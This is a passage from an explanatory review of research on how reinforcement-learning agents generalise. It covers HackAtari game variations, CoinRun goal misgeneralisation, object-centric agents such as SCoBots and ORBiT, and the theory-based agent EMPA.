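People improved on 13 of the 15 games, and improved a great deal on 11. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where police now chase the player constantly but each robbery pays more, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired by then, or that they had settled on a safe route through the old maze that didn't help in the new one. The second explanation would mean that people had the same problem as the agents.

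Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half of its lead over random play on 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse. Bowling is a doubtful case among the ten, because IMPALA's score there rose from 45 to 62. It counts as a loss because random play scored higher, with 63 on the original and 90 on the variation. The other nine include games in which IMPALA ended up with nothing.

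These results show how well players adapt, but little about how well they play. The human participants were beginners who lost badly at Pong and scored 10 points on the altered Breakout, far below IMPALA's 76. PPO's remaining lead over random play in Pong, 5.6 points, is about the same as people's lead on the original game. Blüml and colleagues write in their title that agents are "not even close to Human Intelligence", but in a footnote they define intelligence narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplifications of this kind.

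The comparison also favoured people in several ways. They always played the variation last, after the most practice, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes while the agents could not. A sample instruction page for Freeway told players that all the cars had stopped, which no agent knew. Only about eight or nine people played each game, so the averages are rough. On Frostbite, for example, the 95% interval for the variation runs from 1,369 to 15,306. The exact size of the human gains is therefore unreliable. But none of this explains why PPO, after 200 million frames of Freeway, could hardly cross a road of stopped cars.

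### What a falling score means

An agent's score can fall for reasons other than a shortcut like the one in Pong. When Breakout's paddle and ball turn red, the agent may fail to recognise them, even if its rule for hitting the ball is sound. People avoid this failure of perception because they assume that a ball is still a ball when its colour changes.

Other variations change how the player earns points. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, rescues divers, and shoots sharks and enemy submarines. Without the enemies, people scored 12,192, up from 2,626, while PPO and IMPALA scored zero. Relying on shooting enemies was not necessarily a mistake in the original game, which rewarded it, but the variation shows that the agents had learned little else.

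Some simplifications did help. In Star Gunner, freezing the flying enemies raised IMPALA's score from about 167,000 to 878,000 and DQN's from 59,000 to 235,000. Some changes that people would hardly notice lowered scores sharply. DQN's score on Space Invaders fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel, although PPO and IMPALA were largely unaffected.

HackAtari's tests depend on a human idea of what is easy. Playing with a red ball is the same task as playing with a white one only if the player assumes that colour doesn't matter. A network that has never seen colour vary in training has no evidence for that assumption. HackAtari is therefore better suited to measuring how far an agent shares people's assumptions about these games than to measuring generalisation in a neutral sense. That makes it more useful for deciding whether agents need human biases.

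Object-centric agents coped better with the variations, especially changes of colour, but they too failed on most changes to the gameplay. Blüml and colleagues mention other limitations of their study. Atari games are stylised, so the results may not carry over to realistic settings. The variations have no common scale of difficulty, so it is hard to say how much a given drop in performance matters. Developers may also start tuning agents to these particular changes as the benchmark becomes popular.

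### Rewriting the games

Changing a game's memory mostly lets researchers switch things off. For example, they can stop the monkeys in Kangaroo from appearing, but they cannot move the ladders, because the ladders' positions are not stored in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that anyone can edit the rules directly. Researchers can now turn bonuses into penalties, swap one character's picture for another's, or change gravity.

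The new versions run on graphics processors. On one processor, an agent can complete 100 million steps with pixel input in under an hour, so it is practical to train and test on many variations.

To check that the rewritten games matched the originals in the ways that mattered, the team had one language model compile each game's rules from official documentation and manuals, and a second compare those rules with the new code. People then played the old and new versions side by side. In Frostbite, for example, players build an igloo and normally lose a block each time they reverse an ice floe's direction. The check found that the new code made reversals free once the igloo was complete, which looked like a mistake but matched the original game.

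Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the unmodified games and tested them on variations without further training. Scores fell on most variations, including simplifications and changes of appearance that left the gameplay alone. This supports the HackAtari result with a wider range of changes, but the test is narrower in that it covers one algorithm and no human players. Without human scores, it cannot confirm that a given variation is easy. The researchers also warn that the new games are not exact copies and that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy. A lower score on one of those modifications would not show that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

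### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers had seen agents learn the wrong thing before the Pong discovery, and the best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave agents a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, agents ran past it to the end.

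This is goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from most of the Atari failures because the agent remained skilful, still jumping over obstacles and dodging enemies. An agent that can no longer return the ball in Pong seems to have lost its competence altogether. The distinction is not sharp, though, because one could also describe the Pong agent as quite competently pursuing the goal of matching the opponent's height.

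More levels do not solve the problem if they all share the same coincidence. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 different levels, each with the coin on the right, and it still learned the wrong goal. The study also tested an agent that kept learning in levels with the coin elsewhere. This agent learned to go for the coin, even though it received no information about reward in those levels.

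Varying the coin's position in training helps much more. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were less likely to ignore the coin the more often its position had been random in training. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This is probably because an agent heading for the wall sometimes jumps over a coin in front of it and misses the reward.

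### What a network prefers when the reward does not decide

Agents that lack human biases still have their own. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates what these biases are and whether they follow a pattern.

Each agent was trained to find an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Since the object was always both red and a cross, the agent could not tell from the reward whether colour or shape mattered. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. A further 190 trained with a distractor, an object in the maze that had no effect on the reward.

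Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. By adding a new colour and two new shapes, they obtained 24 objects and so 276 pairs, and they ran 100 trials on each pair. Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose, so their choices might have been erratic. To find out, the researchers gave every object a score for each agent, much like the ratings of chess players, and assumed that

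$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

If an agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could describe its preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs of objects were used to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, so the preferences were largely coherent.

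Shape generally influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did. An agent that had trained on a red cross was more likely to pursue a cross of another colour than some other red object. The cross was the most influential feature, and black was the least. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks, in which other researchers had already found it.

An agent trained on one object and then on another also continued to value features of the first, even when they had no part in the second task. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about whatever was new in the second object.

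### A model of how goals form

To explain these effects, Brown and Young built a model that they call latent policy gradients. It ignores the network's 4.8 million parameters and describes an agent by ten numbers, $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object is a list $\phi$ of ones and zeros that marks which features it has, and its value to the agent is

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

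The matrix $S$ describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how far the agent confuses one feature with another. Training on a goal $g$ raises the goal's value until it reaches a ceiling, $1/\tau$. With no distractor, the result is approximately

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - V(g)}{\lVert S^{\top} g \rVert^2}\, S^{\top} g$$

The fraction includes the gap between the goal's current value and the ceiling, so the less an agent already values a goal, the more it learns from it.

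A small example shows how this produces the effects in the mazes. Suppose that $S$ has a 2 for every shape, a 1 for every colour and zeros elsewhere, that the ceiling is 1, and that all values start at zero. Training on a red cross then gives the cross shape a value of 0.8 and red a value of 0.2, in proportion to the squares of 2 and 1. A blue cross is therefore worth 0.8 and a red ring 0.2, so the agent follows shape rather than colour.

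If the agent next trains on a black cross, it already values that object at 0.8 and has only 0.2 left to learn. Most of this goes to the cross shape, whose value rises to 0.96, while black gets 0.04. An agent that had started with the black cross would have given black 0.2. The value of red stays at 0.2 because the second task doesn't change it.

The full model has 57 fitted settings, which all 298 agents share. It predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives that Brown and Young tried, including one that used only the latest goal. When fitted to agents with a single training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to account for only a small part of the differences between agents.

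Brown and Young trained each agent only once, using one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze. A different network might well favour colour over shape. If so, changing the network could change the goal that an agent learns, even if the reward and training levels stay the same.

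## Can the bias be built into how an agent sees a task?

If changing an agent's network can change the goal it learns, a designer can try to choose a network and input that make it learn the intended goal. Most attempts start by assuming that the world is made of objects, the assumption Dubey and colleagues rank first. The agent receives a list such as "player at height 95, ball at height 80" instead of a grid of pixels. Researchers call such an agent object-centric.

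### From lists of objects to relations

The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In 2008, Carlos Diuk, Andre Cohen and Michael Littman proposed the object-oriented Markov decision process, which describes a state as a set of objects and what happens next in terms of how those objects interact. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, write that such methods aim to let an agent generalise across environments and different numbers of objects.

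The agent and the target can each be in any of the corridor's seven cells, which gives 42 arrangements in which the agent has not yet reached the target. A learner that treats each arrangement as a separate state has to learn the right step 42 times. If it describes the arrangement as "target to the right" or "target to the left", it has to learn the right step only twice.

In the 2008 approach, a person had to decide in advance what the objects and relations were. In 2018, Vinicius Zambaldi and colleagues left part of that job to a relational network. It divides the processed image into cells and applies attention, a mechanism that compares every cell with every other and learns how much weight to give each pair. The network isn't told which cells contain objects. This bias is softer than a handwritten list because it makes relational rules easy to express without ruling out others. It also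 doesn't determine which relation the agent will use. In Pong, the agent could use the gap between the two paddles instead of the gap between paddle and ball.

### From picture to move in a SCoBot

The readable agents that exposed the Pong shortcut are called SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a decision to pass through named concepts that a person can read. SCoBots have two in a row, one for objects and one for relations. Delfosse and colleagues write the whole chain as

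$$s_t \rightarrow \Omega_t \rightarrow \Gamma_t \rightarrow a_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the last few frames of the game and $\Omega_t$ is the list of objects in them. Each entry gives the object's class, its current and previous position, its height and width, its main colour and its orientation.

A set of fixed functions, hand-written rather than learned, then turns the objects into relations, $\Gamma_t$. These functions include the distance between two objects, their distance along one axis, and an object's speed. Suppose that in Pong the agent's paddle is at height 95 and the ball has moved from height 76 to 80 since the previous frame. One function gives a vertical distance of 15 pixels, and another gives a vertical speed of 4 pixels per frame.

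To get from relations to an action, $a_t$, the researchers first train a small neural network by ordinary reinforcement learning, then use an algorithm called VIPER to extract a decision tree that imitates it. They need the network because reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by many tiny adjustments, which suit a network but not a tree of yes-or-no tests. The tree is easy to follow. In Skiing, for example, the agent steers right in one situation because the left flag of the next gate is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

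The tree depends heavily on the relations. When Delfosse and colleagues removed them and left only the objects, the tree-based agents did worse on six of nine games, while the network-based agents did worse on only one, Seaquest. A network can compute the difference between two heights, but a tree tests one number at a time, so without the difference as an input it needs a long series of tests ("is the ball above 80, and if so, is the paddle above 80?") to find out which of two objects is higher.

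After 20 million frames of training, SCoBots did about as well as pixel-based agents on all nine games and slightly better on five. A person had removed concepts that seemed unimportant and, in some games, added rewards. So the narrow, readable channel did not hurt the agents' performance much, at least with that help.

### Deleting the opponent

Without guidance, a SCoBot still learned the Pong shortcut. Its input included the ball, both paddles and all the distances between them, yet it learned to line up with the opponent's paddle. An object list makes "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent" equally easy to learn, and the two rules earned almost the same reward. The design did provide a way to notice the mistake and a simple way to correct it.

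Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects, a step they call concept pruning. The resulting agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. It won by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching, so it did not need the opponent's position.

A person can also prune more finely, by removing one property of an object, one relation, a relation between a particular pair of objects, or an action that does nothing. In Pong, colours are irrelevant, and only the up and down actions matter. A person could also leave the opponent in the list and remove only the vertical distance between the paddles. That might stop a tree from taking the shortcut, but a network that still received both heights could calculate the distance by subtracting one from the other.

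Pruning is a hard bias, and it can remove information the agent needs. Colour doesn't matter in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones, so removing it from every game would do harm. Someone also has to spot a shortcut before it can be pruned.

In the HackAtari tests by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, colour changes had almost no effect on object-centric agents, but most gameplay changes hurt their performance. SCoBots lost the least performance, about 20% overall. The resistance to colour changes is not very surprising, since a ball's coordinates are the same whether it is white or red, but an agent can't work out from coordinates alone what to do when the cars in Freeway stop.

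### Measuring from the player

Object lists normally give positions on the screen, counted from a corner. Derstroff and colleagues think this is a mistake that object-centric research inherited from its early systems. People say that their keys are next to the bowl or behind them, and rarely give coordinates. The proposed alternative, Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor (ORCA), picks one object as the anchor, usually the one the player controls, and measures everything from there. If object $i$ has position $p_i$ and velocity $v_i$, and the anchor has position $p_\psi$ and velocity $v_\psi$, the agent receives

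$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_\psi, \qquad \Delta v_i = v_i - v_\psi$$

In the Atari game Asterix, the player runs along horizontal platforms and collects things such as cauldrons. If we write each position as (platform, column), Asterix might be at (1, 0) and a cauldron at (1, 5). The cauldron's position relative to Asterix is then (1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5), meaning the same platform, five columns to the right. If Asterix is later at (3, 4) and a cauldron is at (3, 9), the relative position is again (3, 9) − (3, 4) = (0, 5). An agent that uses screen coordinates has to learn to run right separately in each place, while an ORCA agent learns it once.

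Velocities work the same way. If the cauldron moves left by one column per step and Asterix runs right by one, the relative velocity is (0, −1) − (0, 1) = (0, −2), so the gap between them closes by two columns per step.

It is easy to see why a shifted scene gives the agent exactly the same input. Moving everything by the same amount $b$ gives

$$(p_i + b) - (p_\psi + b) = p_i - p_\psi$$

Velocities don't change either, because a velocity is the difference between two successive positions, so $b$ cancels. Since the policy receives the same numbers, it assigns the same probabilities to its actions. This holds for any network and needs no extra training.

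The method extends to anchors that face in some direction. The agent then receives $R(p_i - p_\psi)$, where the matrix $R$ turns the scene so that the anchor always faces the same way. Rotating the whole scene by a matrix $R_g$ changes the difference in positions to $R_g(p_i - p_\psi)$ and the anchor's matrix to $R R_g^\top$. Their product, $R R_g^\top R_g (p_i - p_\psi)$, equals the original input because $R_g^\top R_g$ is the identity matrix. The Atari experiments used only the version for shifts, since the player in those games has no meaningful direction.

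ORCA discards the anchor's position on the screen, because it always places the anchor at (0, 0). A player can tell it is near the edge of the screen only if the list of objects includes a fixed one to measure from, as it does in most of the games. The agent can still calculate where the other objects are relative to each other. If a cauldron is at (0, 5) and an enemy at (2, 3) relative to the player, the cauldron is at (−2, 2) relative to the enemy. A graph that links every pair of objects would carry the same information, but the number of links would grow with the square of the number of objects.

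### What the change of coordinates achieved

To process these lists, Derstroff and colleagues built ORBiT, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). It takes each object's type, relative position and relative velocity as one item, uses attention to compare the items, and averages the results before choosing an action. Averaging means that the order of the list doesn't matter and the number of objects can change. As a control, they trained an identical transformer on screen coordinates. They also trained a simpler network, which has a fixed slot for each object, on both kinds of coordinates, and a convolutional network on pixels.

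Each agent trained on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames per game, with five training runs each. To compare games, the researchers used the human-normalised score,

$$\frac{S_{\text{agent}} - S_{\text{random}}}{|S_{\text{human}} - S_{\text{random}}|}$$

which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human reference player. They then averaged the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme scores would not dominate. The table also shows how much of its score each agent lost, without further training, when the researchers shifted the picture, reordered the list of objects, or switched to a HackAtari variation. They ran the shifts and the variations on ten games each.

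| Input and network | Score on 13 games | Loss, picture shifted | Loss, list reordered | Loss, altered games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen coordinates, simple network | 0.62 | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Relative coordinates, simple network | 0.77 | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Screen coordinates, transformer | 0.54 | 50% | about 0 | 30% |
| Relative coordinates, transformer (ORBiT) | 1.10 | about 1% | about 0 | 4% |
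| Pixels, convolutional network | 0.69 | 88% | does not apply | 7% |

Changing the coordinates raised the transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10, above the pixel-based agent's. It also helped the simple network, but by less. The results for shifted pictures follow from the algebra, so they mainly confirm that the program works. More interestingly, both object-centric agents with screen coordinates scored below the pixel-based agent. A clean list of objects apparently gave no advantage until the agent could read the relations directly from it.

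The average is 1.10, but results differ greatly between games. In Asterix, the transformer scored about 10,800 with screen coordinates and 213,500 with relative ones. Relative coordinates also raised its score from −11 to 90 in Boxing and from 217 to 2,449 in Ms. Pac-Man. They made little difference in Breakout, Freeway and Frostbite, and lowered the score from 18 to 13 in Pong. ORBiT had a higher mean score than the pixel-based agent on four games (Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis) and a lower one on eight. "Human level" is therefore a fair description of the middle of the distribution, but not of most individual games.

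The results on the altered games also need careful reading. Changing only the coordinates cut the loss from 30% to 4%, which is a clear gain. In the version of Freeway with stopped cars, the transformer with screen coordinates fell from 31 to 8 while ORBiT stayed at 32. But the pixel-based agent lost only 7%, far less than such agents lost in the original HackAtari study. The ten variations here were partly different, and averaging the middle half of the results leaves out the worst collapses. In Ms. Pac-Man's second maze, ORBiT fell from 2,449 to 214 and the pixel-based agent fell from 3,907 to 466. Measuring positions from the player doesn't help an agent with a maze it has never had to navigate.

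In Pong, both agents with screen coordinates dropped from 18 points to about −20 when the opponent became invisible, as one would expect of agents that rely on the shortcut. Surprisingly, both agents with relative coordinates kept their scores, although nobody had pruned anything. It isn't obvious why, since relative coordinates make the distance to the opponent's paddle just as easy to read as the distance to the ball. The pixel-based agent also kept its 17 points, whereas the pixel-based agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested had dropped to the level of random play, so agents of the same general type evidently don't always learn the same rule.

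Derstroff and colleagues ran two further tests outside Atari. In one, simulated table football, the agent controls four rods with eleven figures, so they chose the ball as the anchor. They trained each kind of agent five times through self-play and matched every run of one kind against every run of another, for 50,000 goals per pairing. ORBiT conceded 73 goals to the transformer with absolute coordinates and 330 to a simple network. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of the coordinates, since the simple network also received different information.

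In the other test, called Tag, the agent must catch a fleeing target in a square arena while five distractors move around. Objects have headings, so this test includes rotation. In 500 steps, ORBiT made 22.4 catches and the same transformer with absolute coordinates made 1.8. Relative coordinates raised the simple network's catches from 5.6 to 21.6, nearly as many as ORBiT's, so in Tag the coordinates mattered much more than the transformer. ORBiT did equally well with anywhere from zero to ten distractors. Most of the gain disappears with an unsuitable anchor.

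### Keeping the picture and hiding the background

An agent can also get information about objects from an edited picture instead of a list of coordinates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) blank out everything in the picture that isn't an object. They tried four versions: object masks keep each object's appearance, binary masks replace every object with a plain white box, class masks give each type of object its own shade, and planes put each type in a separate image. An ordinary convolutional network then learns from the result.

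In ordinary Pong, all of these agents scored a perfect 21, as did agents trained on raw pixels or on a list of object properties. The researchers then made the opponent stop moving after its shot. The list-based agent lost every point, scoring −21, and the pixel-based agent scored −4.4. Agents with masks still won, with average scores from 8 for class masks to 20 for object masks. With an invisible opponent, all four mask versions scored 21 again, and the list-based agent scored −20.9.

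A list of objects, the more abstract input, led to the shortcut, and a picture of the same objects mostly did not. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues point to the convolutional network, whose small filters favour relations between things that are close together. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. In a list, the ball and the opponent are both numbers, with neither marked as nearer. This explanation fits the difference between masks and lists. It does less to explain why raw pixels did so badly, because that agent had the same kind of network and Pong has very little background for masks to hide. There were only three training runs of each type, and the interval for binary masks ran from −2 to 20, so chance may account for some of the difference.

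Masks also protected agents in other games against changes in appearance, but they helped little when the rules changed. In Freeway, for example, agents lost much of their score when the cars behaved differently, whichever input they had trained on.

Hiding the background can remove something the agent needs. It seemed to do no harm in Ms. Pac-Man, where agents that could not see the maze scored 5,880 with object masks and 7,188 with planes, compared with 3,174 for raw pixels. In River Raid, the player flies along a winding river and must avoid the banks. Agents with masks could not see the river, because nobody had counted it as an object, but they scored about 8,000, the same as the pixel-based agent. They had presumably memorized its course. When the researchers straightened the river, the agents with masks scored between 2,700 and 2,950, while the pixel-based agent still scored 6,689.

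One way to reduce this risk is to add the objects to the picture instead of replacing it. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2026) combined the planes with raw pixels in *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* Agents given both were more robust and needed less experience to learn than agents given pixels alone.

### Where the object lists come from

Almost all of these Atari agents are given the objects instead of having to find them, an advantage that few real tasks offer. The lists and masks come from *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), a tool that can read each object's position straight from the game's memory. A robot in a kitchen has no such memory to read. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026), which tests whether such lists help vision-language models play Atari games, treats OCAtari's positions as free of detection errors and uses them as an upper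 bound on what any other source of object positions could achieve.

The objection is partly about fairness. The pixel-based agent has to learn what a ball looks like from reward alone, whereas the object-centric agent is given this knowledge, along with a person's decision about what counts as an object. The objection also weakens some of the evidence for robustness. If the list of objects is read from the game's memory, a red ball appears in it just as a white one would, so an agent's resistance to colour changes is due as much to the tool as to the agent. A detector trained only on white balls might miss the red one.

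Privileged information may be necessary for ORBiT's results, but it is not sufficient. In the experiments by Derstroff and colleagues, the agents with screen coordinates had the same perfect lists as ORBiT and still scored below the pixel-based agent.

Delfosse and colleagues answered the objection more directly by adding errors to the lists. They removed each object with a probability of 5% and randomly shifted the positions of the others, typically by about three pixels along each axis. They based these figures on the error rates of a real detector. Network-based SCoBots trained on the altered lists did about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo.

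This shows that agents can tolerate random errors, which tend to average out over successive frames. The test did not include errors that always affect the same object in the same situation, which are harder to deal with. Delfosse and colleagues also report that object detectors trained without labels can replace the object lists read from memory in a finished agent, but that the agent then plays worse. Agents do better if they train with the detector from the start. ORBiT has not been tested even with random noise, and its anchor must be visible at all times. If the detector lost the player for one frame, every relative position in that frame would be wrong.

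### Agents that find objects for themselves

An agent can instead learn what the objects are from unlabeled images alone. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, tried this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift a block. Their system describes a scene as a set of particles, each with a position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. It learns these by compressing and reconstructing images, and also learns to predict how the particles will move.

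The system described the scene well. It was generally better at reconstructing images than DreamerV3, a leading agent that compresses the whole scene into a single description, and about equally good at predicting them. This was also true for combinations of shape and colour that had not appeared in training. But the agents that learned to act on the system's descriptions did worse than DreamerV3. They learned to reach the block but had trouble grasping and lifting it.

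Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments at which the arm touched the block. The system's description of the block began to change up to ten frames before contact, when the arm was close but the block had not moved. Apparently the system had trouble telling the arm and the block apart when the agent most needed to know where each one was. Four-month-old infants, by contrast, seem to expect an object to hold together as it moves. The link between these changes and the poor grasping is still a hypothesis, and the researchers ran each setting only twice. They suggest giving the agent a running average of each object's description, so that brief disturbances matter less.

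The agent can instead get its objects from vision systems already trained on large collections of images. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) gives a detector a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background". The detector draws a box around anything that matches, and a second system traces the outline of the object inside each box. Both systems stay fixed while the agent trains.

For each outline, the program averages the image features that fall inside it and adds the position of the box. This yields one item per object, and a transformer chooses the action from however many items there are. Brown and Berseth found that training became unstable on the harder tasks without the positions, and that forcing every scene to have the same number of items lowered performance. They also found that synonyms worked just as well as the original words.

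Brown and Berseth tested SegDAC on eight simulated robot tasks with 12 kinds of visual change, such as new colours, textures or lighting. It beat earlier methods designed for such changes by 15% at the easy level, 66% at the medium level and 88% at the hardest. It also learned about as quickly as DrQ-v2, a pixel-based method known for needing little experience. This is better evidence than the Atari results that object-centric agents can cope with a changed appearance, because here the changes could have disrupted object detection and largely did not. The tests don't show whether an agent can cope when objects behave differently, like the stopped cars in Freeway, because it can find every object correctly and still be unable to predict what the objects will do.

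## Can an agent be given human-like theories of how the world works?

An agent that finds every object on the screen still has to work out what the objects do. People seem to do this quickly by assuming that each kind of object follows rules. Theory-based reinforcement learning aims to give agents the same ability by having them learn an explicit causal model of objects and their interactions, called a theory. The agent plans by using this model to predict what its actions will do. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent of this kind called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) and compares it with people on 90 simple video games.

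### A game written as a program

EMPA describes each game in a restricted version of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a small programming language for Atari-style games. A description specifies the kinds of objects, how each kind moves, what happens when objects of two kinds touch, and the conditions for winning and losing.

In Bait, one of the 90 games, the player needs a key to get through a door and has to push boxes into holes to clear the way. The interaction rules would be that a hole destroys a player who touches it, a box and a hole destroy each other, and the door blocks a player without a key. The player wins when no door is left on the board. The theory EMPA learns on the first level still holds on the second because it doesn't include the positions of the boxes.

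VGDL builds in several human assumptions. Objects affect one another only when they touch, which is one of Spelke's principles of infant knowledge. All objects of one kind obey the same rules, and some kinds have simple goals, such as chasing or avoiding other objects. These are hard biases, because EMPA cannot represent a theory that breaks them.

Many theories remain possible even so. For games with ten kinds of objects, Tsividis and colleagues count more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$.

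### How one collision changes the theory

EMPA chooses among these theories with Bayes' rule, using the game's states up to that point as data. The prior is the same for every theory, so the choice depends on how well each one predicts what happened. For collisions, a theory's likelihood at each time step is $1-\varepsilon$ if its rules explain every event that happened and every event they predicted did happen. Otherwise it is $\varepsilon$, a small number.

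Suppose the player is about to touch a yellow block for the first time. EMPA considers 14 types of interaction, such as destroying, teleporting and blocking. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that exactly one of them applies to yellow blocks, so each starts with a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01. The player touches the block and it disappears. The probability that touching a yellow block destroys it is now

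$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 13 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.99}{1.12} \approx 0.88$$

If a second yellow block also disappears, the probability rises to $0.9801 / (0.9801 + 13 \times 0.0001)$, or about 0.999. The rule covers every yellow block in the game, including those on levels the player has not reached.

To save computation, EMPA keeps only the most probable interaction rules. When an event contradicts one, it looks for the simplest condition that would explain the exception. For example, a door might block the player once, then let them through after they pick up a key. The rule "doors always block" has a likelihood of $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The rule "doors block a player without a key" has a likelihood of $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$, which is 99 times as high.

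EMPA can learn how things move just by watching. A projectile that moves one square right per step has only one possible next position, whereas an object that wanders at random has five equally likely ones. If an object moves one square right three times in a row, the evidence favours the projectile by $5^3 = 125$ to one.

### Curiosity and planning

Since one contact is nearly enough to determine a rule, EMPA explores by trying to bring together every pair of kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch. Ten kinds make only 45 pairs of different kinds, which helps explain how EMPA can search such a huge set of theories in a few hundred steps. When the player picks something up, EMPA tries the player's earlier contacts again, because holding a key may change what a door does. It also tries to remove all objects of a kind, in case that wins the game.

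To plan, EMPA uses its most probable theory as a simulator and searches through the outcomes of different actions. Most of these games give no reward until the player has done several things in the right order, so the planner adds rewards for partial progress. If the theory is that the player wins by collecting all the diamonds, collecting one diamond is a subgoal, and moving closer to the nearest diamond earns a smaller reward. The planner discards simulated states in which nothing new has happened. EMPA plans again if the player or a nearby dangerous object ends up somewhere the simulator did not predict.

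### People, EMPA and deep agents on 90 games

Tsividis and colleagues recruited 300 people, who each played six games, so that 20 people played each game. They drew every object as a plain coloured block to hide its meaning, and shuffled the colours between players. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts.

The researchers measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{w}{n} \times \frac{w}{t}$$

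where $w$ is the number of levels the player won, $n$ is the number of levels in the game and $t$ is the number of steps the player took. A player who wins all five levels of Bait in 1,000 steps scores $1 \times 5/1000 = 0.005$. DDQN, an improved version of the DQN algorithm, needed 250,000 steps to win the first two levels and never won a third. That is worth at most $0.4 \times 2/250{,}000 = 0.0000032$, more than 1,500 times less.

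EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and EMPA beat people on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a more advanced variant of DDQN, did no better on average. EMPA also divided its time between useful, harmful and irrelevant objects much as people did. It touched deadly objects only a few times before avoiding them, while DDQN often touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

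EMPA needed its exploration and planning methods as well as its theory. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its curiosity-driven exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed badly on games where the player has to do several things before finding out how to win. Without its subgoals, its measure of distance to a goal or its pruning of imagined states, it could not win any level of some games. These weakened versions failed about as often as DDQN.

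EMPA also started with a great deal of help:

- It received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, along with the events that took place when objects touched.
- It knew which object was the player, what kind of movement the player had and which objects were walls, although it had to discover that walls block movement.
- The game waited for EMPA to choose each action, and EMPA could spend up to 24 hours on a game. People played in real time.

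Each run covered one game, so the results show that a theory carries over to new layouts but don't show whether EMPA can adapt when the rules change. In principle it should handle a case like Freeway's stopped cars, because it would detect that the cars were not moving and plan a path between them.

### Which theories are possible and which are likely

VGDL limits the form of a theory, but EMPA's uniform prior treats all the theories VGDL can express as equally likely, which people do not seem to do. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, distinguish syntactic biases, which constrain a theory's structure, from semantic biases, which constrain its content. The assumption that events happen when two kinds of objects touch is a syntactic bias. An expectation that anything chasing the player is dangerous would be a semantic one.

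Before the player has touched a red block, EMPA's uniform prior over 14 interactions gives a 7% chance that the block destroys the player, even if the block has been chasing the player around the screen. EMPA then has the player touch the block to learn what it does. Someone who starts with a probability of 80% would keep away, and might never need to lose a life to learn the rule.

Pouncy and Gershman catalogued semantic biases that people show in video games and built them into a theory-based agent. With these biases, the agent learned more like people than it did with syntactic constraints alone. Pouncy's dissertation, *Theory-based reinforcement learning* (2022), describes the work that led to this agent. He first designed a task in which people had to generalise from a few example states to many others, and found that several existing models of decision-making could not reproduce their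 behaviour. He then added structure learning to the theory-based framework and tested particular biases against people's behaviour. People's learning was consistent with a range of semantic and syntactic biases.

Making an agent learn more like a person can make it play better or worse. Tsividis and colleagues mention that EMPA would have benefited from one semantic bias that people have, the knowledge that a game almost always has exactly one way to win. After finding a way to win, people stick to it, while EMPA may keep looking for others. But people also overlook useful actions, and an agent that copied this tendency would fit the human data better and play worse.

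There is some evidence that people represent games as theories. *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of such theories in the prefrontal cortex, based on brain scans of people learning to play games.

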